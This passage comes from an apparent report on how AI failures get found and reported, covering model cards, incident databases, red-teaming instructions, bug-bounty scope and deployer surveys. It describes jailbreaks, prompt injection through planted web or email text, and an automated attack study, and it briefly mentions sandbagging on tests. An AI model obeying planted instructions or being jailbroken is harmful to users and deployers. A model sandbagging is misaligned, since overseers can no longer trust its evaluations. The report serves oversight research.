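| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step |

xAI's introduction also sets out the scope of its whole safety assessment. Bias, privacy, false information, over-reliance and effects on society are not among the headings, though a test of the model's honesty, for instance, could come under loss of control. Google DeepMind takes a more general approach in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), describing its cards as essential information about known limitations, mitigations and safety performance.

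The same priorities appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many of these frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping with weapons or AI research, and on tendencies such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Very few recorded incidents involve these dangers. Of the 283 cases classified under malicious use in the AI Incident Database, 193 concern fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 concern disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns. The other 6 concern cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Of the 261 system failures, 253 involve poor capability or robustness, so at most 8 involve an AI pursuing its own goals or having dangerous capabilities. The classification covers about two thirds of the incidents now in the database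 and leaves out the most recent ones.

The label "malicious use" covers two different concerns. The laboratories' summaries stress rare and catastrophic misuse, while the database mostly records scams, fake images and propaganda. Someone who counted only the label would miss this difference and find good agreement. The laboratories have reason to focus on rare misuse, because one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill more people than all the incidents in the database put together, and a developer should look for such dangers before they produce any incidents.

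### What release reports leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how well developers report less dramatic failures. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and scored each on seven subjects. A report got 0 for omitting a subject, 1 for a vague remark such as "our model can exhibit bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The table shows five companies' average scores on six of the subjects.

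| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
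| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The scores measure what companies report, and a company may run tests it never publishes. Reuel and colleagues also left out weapons and loss of control. The table still shows considerable differences between companies. Google on average reported at least something on every subject, while Mistral reported almost nothing except on unequal performance.

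These results help explain how bias can dominate the model cards on Hugging Face even though some large developers now report on it in less detail. A sentence saying that a model may be biased counts as a full mention in Rao's catalogue but gets only 1 point in this study's scoring. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague remarks for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

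Across all developers, the decline is clearest for environmental costs, where the average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Bias scores were less steady, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, when a different and smaller set of models came out.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025, and some of them described leaving things out on purpose. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another, from a commercial developer, said companies consider bias but in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulation.

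Ten interviews cannot show how common such decisions are, but they are better evidence than an omission from a model card because they can show whether a developer failed to notice a problem or noticed it and kept quiet. Interviewees gave more innocent reasons for other omissions, saying that good methods for measuring many social effects did not exist and that they lacked the staff to develop them. Sensitive content gets the most attention partly because it is easier to measure and partly because an offensive answer can embarrass the company that sells the model.

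Outside researchers fill some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues examined 248 sources published after release, mostly by third parties, and found that third-party evaluations scored 2.64 on average, against 0.56 for commercial developers' release reports. The method partly explains the difference. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias was included because it dealt with bias, whereas a release report scored zero on every subject it omitted. Outsiders also cannot cover every subject. They can test a model for stereotypes, but only the company knows how much computing power it used or what it paid its data labellers.

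### Company research before and after release

Published research also shows what large developers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers left out system cards and divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

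Keyword searches and a language model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model then sorted into eight areas. Companies concentrated on two of these areas, alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Most of this work takes place before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

A separate keyword search covered eight sensitive topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Papers on these topics made up 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. The gap is only two percentage points, though Strauss and colleagues call the companies' share severe neglect. The search also misses papers whose titles and abstracts use other words.

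The differences between topics are more informative than the totals. By the paper's count, misinformation accounted for about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers, and the figures for medicine were almost the same. Factual and coding errors accounted for 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. Companies therefore devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did to whether the model gets things right, and a smaller share to medical use and misinformation. The pattern in the Hugging Face cards is similar, although the developers and documents are quite different.

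The sample included nothing from either group on addiction to AI systems or on people forming relationships with them. OpenAI has since released figures on conversations about suicide, which suggests that a company can study such harms if it chooses to.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of papers to commercial pressure, since publishing evidence of harm may invite lawsuits, and to a school of thought in AI safety that treats the model itself, and its possible future autonomy, as the main source of danger. Their data do not test either explanation. The shortage also does not prove that companies do little work in this area, because they also correct their models in response to complaints and internal tests. Google DeepMind published noticeably less in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

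Some research examines real use, but it covers some users better than others. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy. According to Strauss and colleagues, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build products on its models. It would not have covered a shop's AI assistant that invented a returns policy.

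## What red teams and bug bounties find, and how their rules limit it

Developers also learn about failures by asking people to look for them, through red-teaming and bug bounties. The organizer, usually the developer, picks the target, writes the instructions and sets the reward.

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for getting leading companies' models to break their safety rules. OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). However, none of the main laboratories has a standing reward for reporting that a shop's chatbot has invented a returns policy.

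The findings of red teams and bug bounties depend on what the company asks participants to look for, as well as on the system. A red team may report no racial bias because the model has none, or because the company told the team to look for something else, such as whether the model helps with weapons.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collects 228 earlier exercises and methods. People did the testing in 38 and programs in the other 190. The researchers found that the testers' instructions differed in thirteen ways.

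| What differs | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, or complete sample attacks |
| Definition of harm | None, or a list of categories with criteria for each |
| Testers' expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence |
| Target | A text chatbot, or an AI agent already in use |
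| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Division of labour | One role, or separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting |
| Judging | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score that guides the next attack |
| Form of the report | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Time and budget | Thirty minutes to two weeks, sometimes with a limit on the number of attempts |
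| Timing | Everyone together at an event, or each tester working alone |
| Incentive | Fixed pay, prize money or an appeal to help make AI safe |

One red-teaming exercise simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while another named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. Two teams could test the same model for the same kind of harm in almost entirely different ways. Readers often cannot see these differences because many red-teaming reports omit the instructions, in some cases to prevent misuse.

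### 22,500 simulated attacks

Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the instructions matter. They started with five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set at three levels of detail to name either harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the specific version also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

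This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same model, using the same method throughout, followed each set to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every response out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures left 20,812 usable results.

| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Middling | Specific |
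|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Across all three kinds of harm combined, very broad and very specific instructions succeeded more often than those in between. But the higher success of very specific instructions came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell as instructions became more specific. The researchers think that naming a notorious danger makes a well-guarded model refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, against about 5% for the other two levels of detail. For autonomy, the researchers suggest that a narrow target left the attacker with fewer promising directions.

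The scoring could also explain part of the difference, because an attacker that has to find "physical harm" can pick something mild, and a mild success counts as much as a recipe for poison. Each level of detail had only one example per kind of harm, so an example other than ricin might have produced a different pattern.

Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time and long ones 19.2%, but medium-length ones only 14.9%. Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

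The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the level of detail. The researchers chose the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original documents. Testing their effect therefore meant comparing different organisations' documents, which also differ in many other ways.

The kind of harm affected attack success almost as much as the target model did. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching target models changed them by about 1.31. If an attack succeeded 17% of the time, these factors would raise the rate to only about 20% and 21%. By one standard measure, the instructions, the kind of harm and the target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with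 a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

The experiment has important limits as a comparison of what different groups notice, because its testers were programs. A program given the words "psychological harm" cannot draw on its own distressing experience with a chatbot. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies with people.

They also measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attacks exposed. Suppose one team succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, always by getting the same dangerous recipe, while another succeeds in 10 of 100 and finds a different failure each time. The second team has told the developer far more about how the model fails, even though its success rate is half as high.

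Feffer and colleagues conclude that the people who design a red-teaming exercise largely decide which risks it covers. Their figures do not measure coverage, but the conclusion hardly depends on them, because an exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms nobody looked for.

### How employers direct red teams

Red teams get their instructions from managers who also have a product to release. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most worked at technology companies, and five were university researchers.

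Timing was a common problem. Eleven people said that red-teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem may mean redesigning the product and delaying the launch.

One red team testing a weather prediction system paused the sensors connected to the AI and generated false disaster warnings. Its leaders first thought the fake warnings might make good publicity on social media, but they ordered the attacks to stop once they understood what the flaw meant. "They want the blue team to win," a tester on the team said. The blue team, which defends the system, could not repair the fault because it lay in the system's basic design. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

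In the weather case, the red team noticed the problem, but managers stopped the team from going further. Both work for the developer, so a developer's staff may have disagreed about a problem that the developer doesn't report. An outsider who saw only the final report might conclude that these companies had missed the problems.

Some employers limited in advance what their testers looked for. A social media company gave each member of a four-person team a list of keywords to monitor in comments that its AI wrote under users' posts, and the team discussed only those keywords. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. This method can find banned words, but it would miss a false statement that contains none, such as the wrong deadline for returning a sofa.

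An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators were unlikely to single out one company when violations were common. The engineer thought being the safest would mean sacrificing the customer's experience.

Few of the red teams used research on actual users. When asked whom they were protecting, people gave vague answers such as "consumers" or "teenagers". Ren and colleagues describe a company building an AI therapy product that did consult psychologists. The psychologists provided sound questionnaires but didn't know how users would react to receiving them from an AI. Users found them confusing or annoying, and long ones made some people anxious, so the company shortened them.

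Red teams also tended to have little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained about how it affected them. People in such positions may find it hard to insist on unwelcome findings.

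Seventeen interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. The researchers found some interviewees through others, and companies elsewhere work under different laws. The accounts of managers' motives come from the testers, who had reason to be frustrated.

### Specialists, the public and speakers of other languages

Companies usually choose specialists as testers, but specialists have gaps in their knowledge too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research finding that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. It also notes that most testing is in English. It mainly criticises red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the product around it, the people using it and the organisation that decided to build it.

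Majumdar and colleagues propose starting red-teaming before any code exists, by asking whether a problem needs AI, and continuing through seven stages until the system is retired. In the furniture shop, a team working this way would ask early on what happens when a customer relies on a wrong answer.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend using several kinds of tester together. Experts can simulate sophisticated attacks or recognise dangerous errors in their own field. Programs can try many more prompts than people. Members of the public, who need no training in attacks, can find uses that experts did not think of and failures that appear only in a particular language or culture.

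This division of labour is plausible, but Schwartz and colleagues give no counts of what each kind of tester found. A proper comparison would give specialists, members of the public and speakers of several languages the same system, instructions and amount of time, then count the failure modes that only one group found. Comparing existing exercises does not work because they usually differ in target, rules and pay as well as testers. For example, if a public event finds more stereotypes than an expert review does, that may be because the organisers asked for them.

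Schwartz and colleagues also separate red-teaming from field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system fairly naturally over days or weeks. The difference matters for the sofa case because a customer who asks about returns is not trying to break anything, and an attacker has little reason to ask an ordinary question hundreds of times. If the assistant invents a rule in one conversation out of 500, a team that holds 100 ordinary conversations has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance.

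### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties are open to more people than red teams are, and at least one company has used one to look for bias. In 2021, Twitter invited outsiders to examine the program that cropped photos for its timeline. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that the program favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another winner, Roya Pakzad, found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Neither finding involved a break-in or a data leak, so an ordinary security bounty would have had no category for them.

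Today's large programmes mostly pay for security flaws. The main exception is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules. Several programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected researchers for universal ones, which work on a range of forbidden questions. In a prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants text in a web page or email, for example, and an AI system reads the text and treats it as an instruction.

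OpenAI's security programme makes the biggest payments. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that it pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety programme that covers misuse that does not count as a security flaw. It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

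Google's AI bug bounty pays up to $20,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), or $30,000 with bonuses (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). The table also draws on Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and the policy Anthropic published in May 2026.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Problems that are not security flaws | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
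| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks; rude answers; information that is easy to find online | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology (by application) | Universal jailbreaks on questions about biological dangers | All other subjects | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 if the only result is a new warning in the documentation; more for other flaws |
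| Anthropic, by invitation | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary jailbreaks | Up to $15,000 in an early round |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Jailbreaks, prompt injections as such, alignment problems, hallucinations | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws that affect customers | Problems with content; prompt injections that affect only the attacker | $250 to $30,000 |

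The biology programme shows how precisely a company can define a target. The earlier round in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one application. To win $25,000, a researcher had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions without setting off its moderation system. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in July and made the programme permanent. A bounty this specific can test a particular safeguard well, but it reveals little about failures the company has not already thought of.

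Payments also vary within programmes. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for an attack that runs the attacker's own code, but only up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", meaning interference with the model's responses. A researcher who wants to earn a living will probably concentrate on attacks that run code.

Published counts are scarce. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and March 2026, or about eleven a month, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products before its new programme began, according to SecurityWeek. Both figures cover only rewarded reports, so they don't show how many reports the companies turned down or how many people had complained about false or offensive answers.

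The rules on duplicates also remove information about how easy a flaw is to notice. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and Microsoft normally pays nothing for a flaw it already knows about. It is reasonable not to pay fifty people for the same flaw, but a researcher looking at the payments can't tell whether one person reported it or fifty did.

### Failures that earn nothing

None of these programmes has a standing reward for reporting false answers, bad advice, stereotypes or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Microsoft's short-lived bounty for its workplace version of Copilot, open only to people at a hacking event in early 2026, explicitly excluded content that appeared "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive". It also excluded faults in agents that customers had designed badly, an exclusion that would cover many deployers' mistakes.

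Google's (2023) bounty criteria also left out copyright complaints, which went to a separate channel, and harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting a dangerous answer that anyone could find online. People who appear in deepfakes have even less to gain from a bounty, because no system was breached.

Under its safety programme, OpenAI may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear, specific fix. A persistent researcher might get a dangerous pattern of medical advice accepted. The customer with the sofa almost certainly would not get her complaint accepted, because she cannot see the assistant's instructions and so cannot say what needs fixing.

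Thresholds also exclude some security problems. For attacks in which planted text takes over an agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that worked 10% of the time would not qualify, although a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people could expect about 100 victims.

As a result, bounty findings are a poor match for recorded incidents. Privacy and security, the category closest to what most bounties pay for, made up only 8% of the incidents that Pooja Rao's team sorted, compared with 27% for bias and toxic content. Even allowing for bias in news reports, bounty payments are not a reliable sample of how AI fails.

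The companies have a practical case for the exclusions. A security flaw usually has a clear test and a clear fix, while false answers are far more numerous and harder to fix one at a time. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day and one in a thousand contained a false statement, paying Microsoft's minimum of $250 for each would cost $25 million a day. Google says a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". But Twitter paid for patterns of bad cropping rather than for each badly cropped photo, and a company could do the same for hallucinations.

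The companies accept many of these reports without paying for them. Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, Microsoft has a category called "AI derived harm" on its reporting site, and Google has reporting functions inside its products. A person who reports a false answer may therefore reach the developer, but outsiders can't see what happens next. These channels are also little help to someone using a different company's product. The sofa customer, for example, was on the shop's website and may not have known whose model was answering.

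Confidentiality also keeps some successful findings out of public view. Researchers in OpenAI's biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic asks people not to reveal a flaw until it gives them written permission. There are good reasons for this, particularly with biological weapons, but a developer and a dozen outsiders can know all about a failure that isn't in any database.

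### A standard form for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would accept reports of a much wider range of faults. Its 34 authors have links to 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and universities. Two of the organisations, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run bounty programmes for other companies and could gain business from the idea.

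In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel start from the problem that researchers often do not know what to report, when or to whom. A flaw found in one model may also affect competitors' models, yet researchers commonly tell one company or nobody. Longpre and Appel summarise the remedy as a standard reporting form, better protection for researchers and a shared office to pass reports on.

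The form has fields for the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to deal with first. For flaws in a model's answers, researchers should add statistics on how often the bad answer appears. For example, a researcher could report that the furniture shop's assistant promised 60 days in 3 of 1,500 conversations about returns, when the shop allows 30. This is far more useful than a screenshot because an engineer can repeat the test after a repair and see whether the rate has fallen.

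Researchers would also get a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Many terms of service prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and a cautious lawyer could think either ban covers an ordinary safety test. Anthropic's bounty policy already includes this promise for research on "vulnerabilities", but it is unclear whether a study of bias would qualify. Longpre and colleagues want developers to combine this protection with bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They also want a reporting site where people can stay anonymous and follow the progress of a repair. Anthropic takes reports of model problems by email, which does not do this well.

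The shared office, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who might need it. Depending on the flaw, that could include the developer, the companies that host the model, the makers of products built on it and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. On its bounty page, Microsoft currently tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, so they have to work out which company is at fault. The office could do that for them and warn other deployers of the same model. Combining these reports with complaints and incident records is a larger task that belongs to an oversight body.

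One objection to a broader scope is that companies would receive too many weak reports. This is a serious concern now that anyone can ask an AI to write a convincing bug report, and Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. Requiring reproducible steps and statistics on the form would filter out many weak reports, though somebody would still have to check the numbers.

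Companies may also fear that a safe harbour would protect attackers who claim to be researchers, but the proposed promise applies only if there is no evidence that the person broke the rules of engagement. It is harder to settle who should judge the researcher's conduct. Anthropic's current promise depends on its own "sole determination" that the researcher acted in good faith, which gives the company's critics limited reassurance.

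Sharing a report with twenty companies also makes it more likely to leak before all of them have fixed the flaw. Longpre and Appel would let the centre set delays for sensitive cases and handle requests to extend them. That should work reasonably well for hosted products, but less well for models that people have already downloaded, because no company can force users to update every copy.

The proposal's main limitation is that it suits researchers much better than ordinary users. Someone who lost money after a single conversation cannot provide statistics from 1,500 more conversations. She may not know the model's name or be able to cite a developer policy that the answer violated. The centre could accept an incomplete form and get the missing details from the shop, but only if the shop cooperated. The target of a deepfake, who never used the system, might be able to enter only a description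 of the picture.

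## What deployers say goes wrong: surveys and interviews

Deployers rarely publish anything like a system card, so most public evidence about the failures they encounter comes from researchers who interviewed or surveyed them. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed another 86, and compared the answers with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The participants are deployers, and those who train a model further are also developers.

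### Concerns of people who build on other companies' models

The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed the 13 who turned up, along with five people they knew in industry. They discarded two interviews that produced nothing useful. They recruited the survey respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and removed anyone who could not give a believable description of an AI project they had worked on.

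The interviewees' concerns fell into three groups: data, the model's behaviour, and misuse. Gao and colleagues turned each concern into a survey question and then labelled every incident using the same list.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |
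| Unreliable behaviour, including hallucination | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 87% | 2.1% |
| Problems in data used to adapt the model | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Problems in the model's original training data | 5 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data and models | 4 | 84% | 3.1% |

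Interviewees stressed harmful output and reliability, which are also the two most common labels among the incidents. They said less about misuse, or unintended use, which covers both using software for something it was not built for and trusting it too much, as when a company lets a program dismiss employees without human review. Gao and colleagues conclude that deployers pay too little attention to misuse.

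The interviews only weakly support that conclusion, because eight people raised reliability and six raised unintended use. The survey doesn't help much either, because respondents rated nearly everything as important. On a five-point scale, malicious use averaged 4.35, slightly above reliability at 4.27. Unintended use came last at 4.21, but harmful output, which most interviewees had raised, scored only 4.24.

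Respondents' accounts of what they do about each problem are more informative. About 27% gave low priority to testing for misuse, compared with 16% for testing the model's behaviour. They also reported adjusting their models and systems less often in response to misuse. This is some evidence that deployers do less about misuse, even though they call it important when asked.

The incident figures should also be read with care. Pooja Rao's team classified only 24% of almost the same set of incidents as system failures, compared with 50.3% in Gao and colleagues' analysis. Rao's team gave each incident one category, while Gao and colleagues allowed several, and 15.1% of their incidents involved both unreliable behaviour and unintended use. The incidents and the survey also cover different mixes of systems. Software that interprets or produces images and video accounts for 43% of the incidents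 but only 15% of the survey respondents' projects, so many respondents would have little reason to worry about failures such as a self-driving car running a red light.

The widest gap in the table is for data, which nearly all respondents considered important but which rarely appears in incidents. The press probably under-reports data problems, as Li and colleagues expected, so the deployers' answers cover problems that are mostly missing from the public record.

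The study's method limits what it can show about omissions. When interviewees brought up indirect harms such as carbon emissions, the interviewer steered them back to technical failures. The survey then asked only about concerns raised in the interviews, so the results could not include a failure that none of the 16 interviewees had mentioned.

Of the practices in the survey, deployers collected user feedback about AI failures least often, with an average of 2.86 out of 4, and almost 13% of respondents never collected it. Several interviewees who worked on open-source software said they released it "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards. A deployer can't match a complaint with the conversation log unless someone at the company reads the complaint.

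### Reliability ahead of governance in working agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They received 306 survey responses and based their main analysis on 86 systems that were in use or in a final trial. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, including one that prepares insurance paperwork and one that diagnoses faults in websites.

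Every question in the survey was optional, and only 29 people answered the one that asked them to rank five kinds of challenge. Eleven of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first, five (17%) chose "compliance and user trust", and one (3%) chose "transparency and governance". The 29 were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the true shares could easily be anywhere from 23% to 56% for technical performance and from 1% to 17% for governance.

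The categories also favour technical performance, which includes reliability, speed, growth in the number of users and the cost of computing. Bias, accountability and the ability to explain a decision fall under governance. More importantly, the question was about obstacles to building and running an agent. A team could rank reliability first because unreliable agents never get released, and still believe that a biased agent would do more damage. The interviews are nevertheless consistent with the survey ranking. Teams said they put the quality and correctness of answers ahead of security, even though 69% of the systems for which respondents described data use retrieve confidential or sensitive data.

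Teams mostly handle unreliability by restricting agents and supervising them closely. About 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half serve the company's employees, who can correct mistakes before a customer sees them. Some agents can read data but not change it. Of the 31 respondents who described how they check their agents' work, 74% relied on people and 52% used another language model as a judge, often together.

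When an engineer rejects an agent's bad suggestion, the company may log the failure internally, but no customer, journalist or model developer will hear about it.

Human checking may also catch less than the 74% suggests. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The interviewees rated over-reliance highest among five risks of language models, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's answers. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions and "we are not even noticing it".

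Other studies from 2026 broadly support the finding that deployers concentrate on whether the product works. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build agents at IBM. Nineteen raised inaccurate results, which get worse when an agent builds each step on the last. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and fourteen about agents leaking company secrets or personal information. When asked to rank risks, the interviewees explained their choices mainly by how the risks would affect the agent's performance, its adoption and its compliance with the law.

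*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people about how they evaluate products built on language models. Their teams have to judge qualities that are hard to define, often with tight deadlines and little money. This gives them a practical reason to concentrate on failures that stop the product working, which are easier to recognise than slight unfairness to some users.

Models have improved a great deal since many of these interviews, so complaints about a particular model's knowledge may already be out of date. Thurner and colleagues expect organisational problems, such as poorly connected data, to last longer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, measured for example by whether an agent gives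 the same result when it repeats a task.

### Abandoned projects and commercial interests

Pan and colleagues concentrated on working systems, which let them ask how teams get agents to work, but their main results don't explain much about why other teams gave up. Suppose 100 companies start building agents. Lawyers stop 30 projects over privacy, another 30 fail because the agent is too unreliable, and 40 go live. A survey of those 40 might find hardly anyone who calls compliance the main problem, even though it ended as many projects as unreliability did.

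Conference talks provide some evidence about failed projects. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 138 recorded talks by people who build agents, then reviewed the results themselves. Speakers described unstable early versions and difficulty connecting agents to tools and memory. They also said that several ideas for agents had failed because they did not meet a business need, a reason that would not fit any of the five categories in Pan's ranking. Conference speakers are not a neutral sample, though, because companies seldom send people to describe embarrassing failures.

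Companies that sell AI tools and advice also run surveys. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, and consulting firms have published similar reports. A vendor chooses the questions, probably reaches many of its own customers, and benefits if the most common problem is one its product solves. Such a survey can still be accurate, but its ranking of problems deserves less trust than one from researchers who don't sell AI products or advice.

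Academic studies have commercial ties too. Some of Pan's co-authors work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the project received gifts from Amazon, Google and other companies. In the IBM study, the three people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time. Lee and colleagues tried to limit the effect by discussing the analysis with researchers outside the company. They recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, so their interviewees were probably more alert to risk than most.

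### Failures in the system around the model

Besides running a model, a deployed product may search a company's documents, call other programs, remember earlier conversations and act with an employee's access rights. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 accounts from practitioners and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Normally only the deployer can trace the cause, because even a developer that sees the model's input usually cannot tell, for example, that a document in it was out of date.

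*Retrieval* is the step in which a system looks up information for the model to use. The coding agents that Jarmak describes first pick out the files that seem relevant to a task. If they leave out the file containing the bug, the model never receives it, and even a very capable model will probably get the repair wrong. The furniture shop's assistant could fail in the same way if its search retrieved last year's returns policy.

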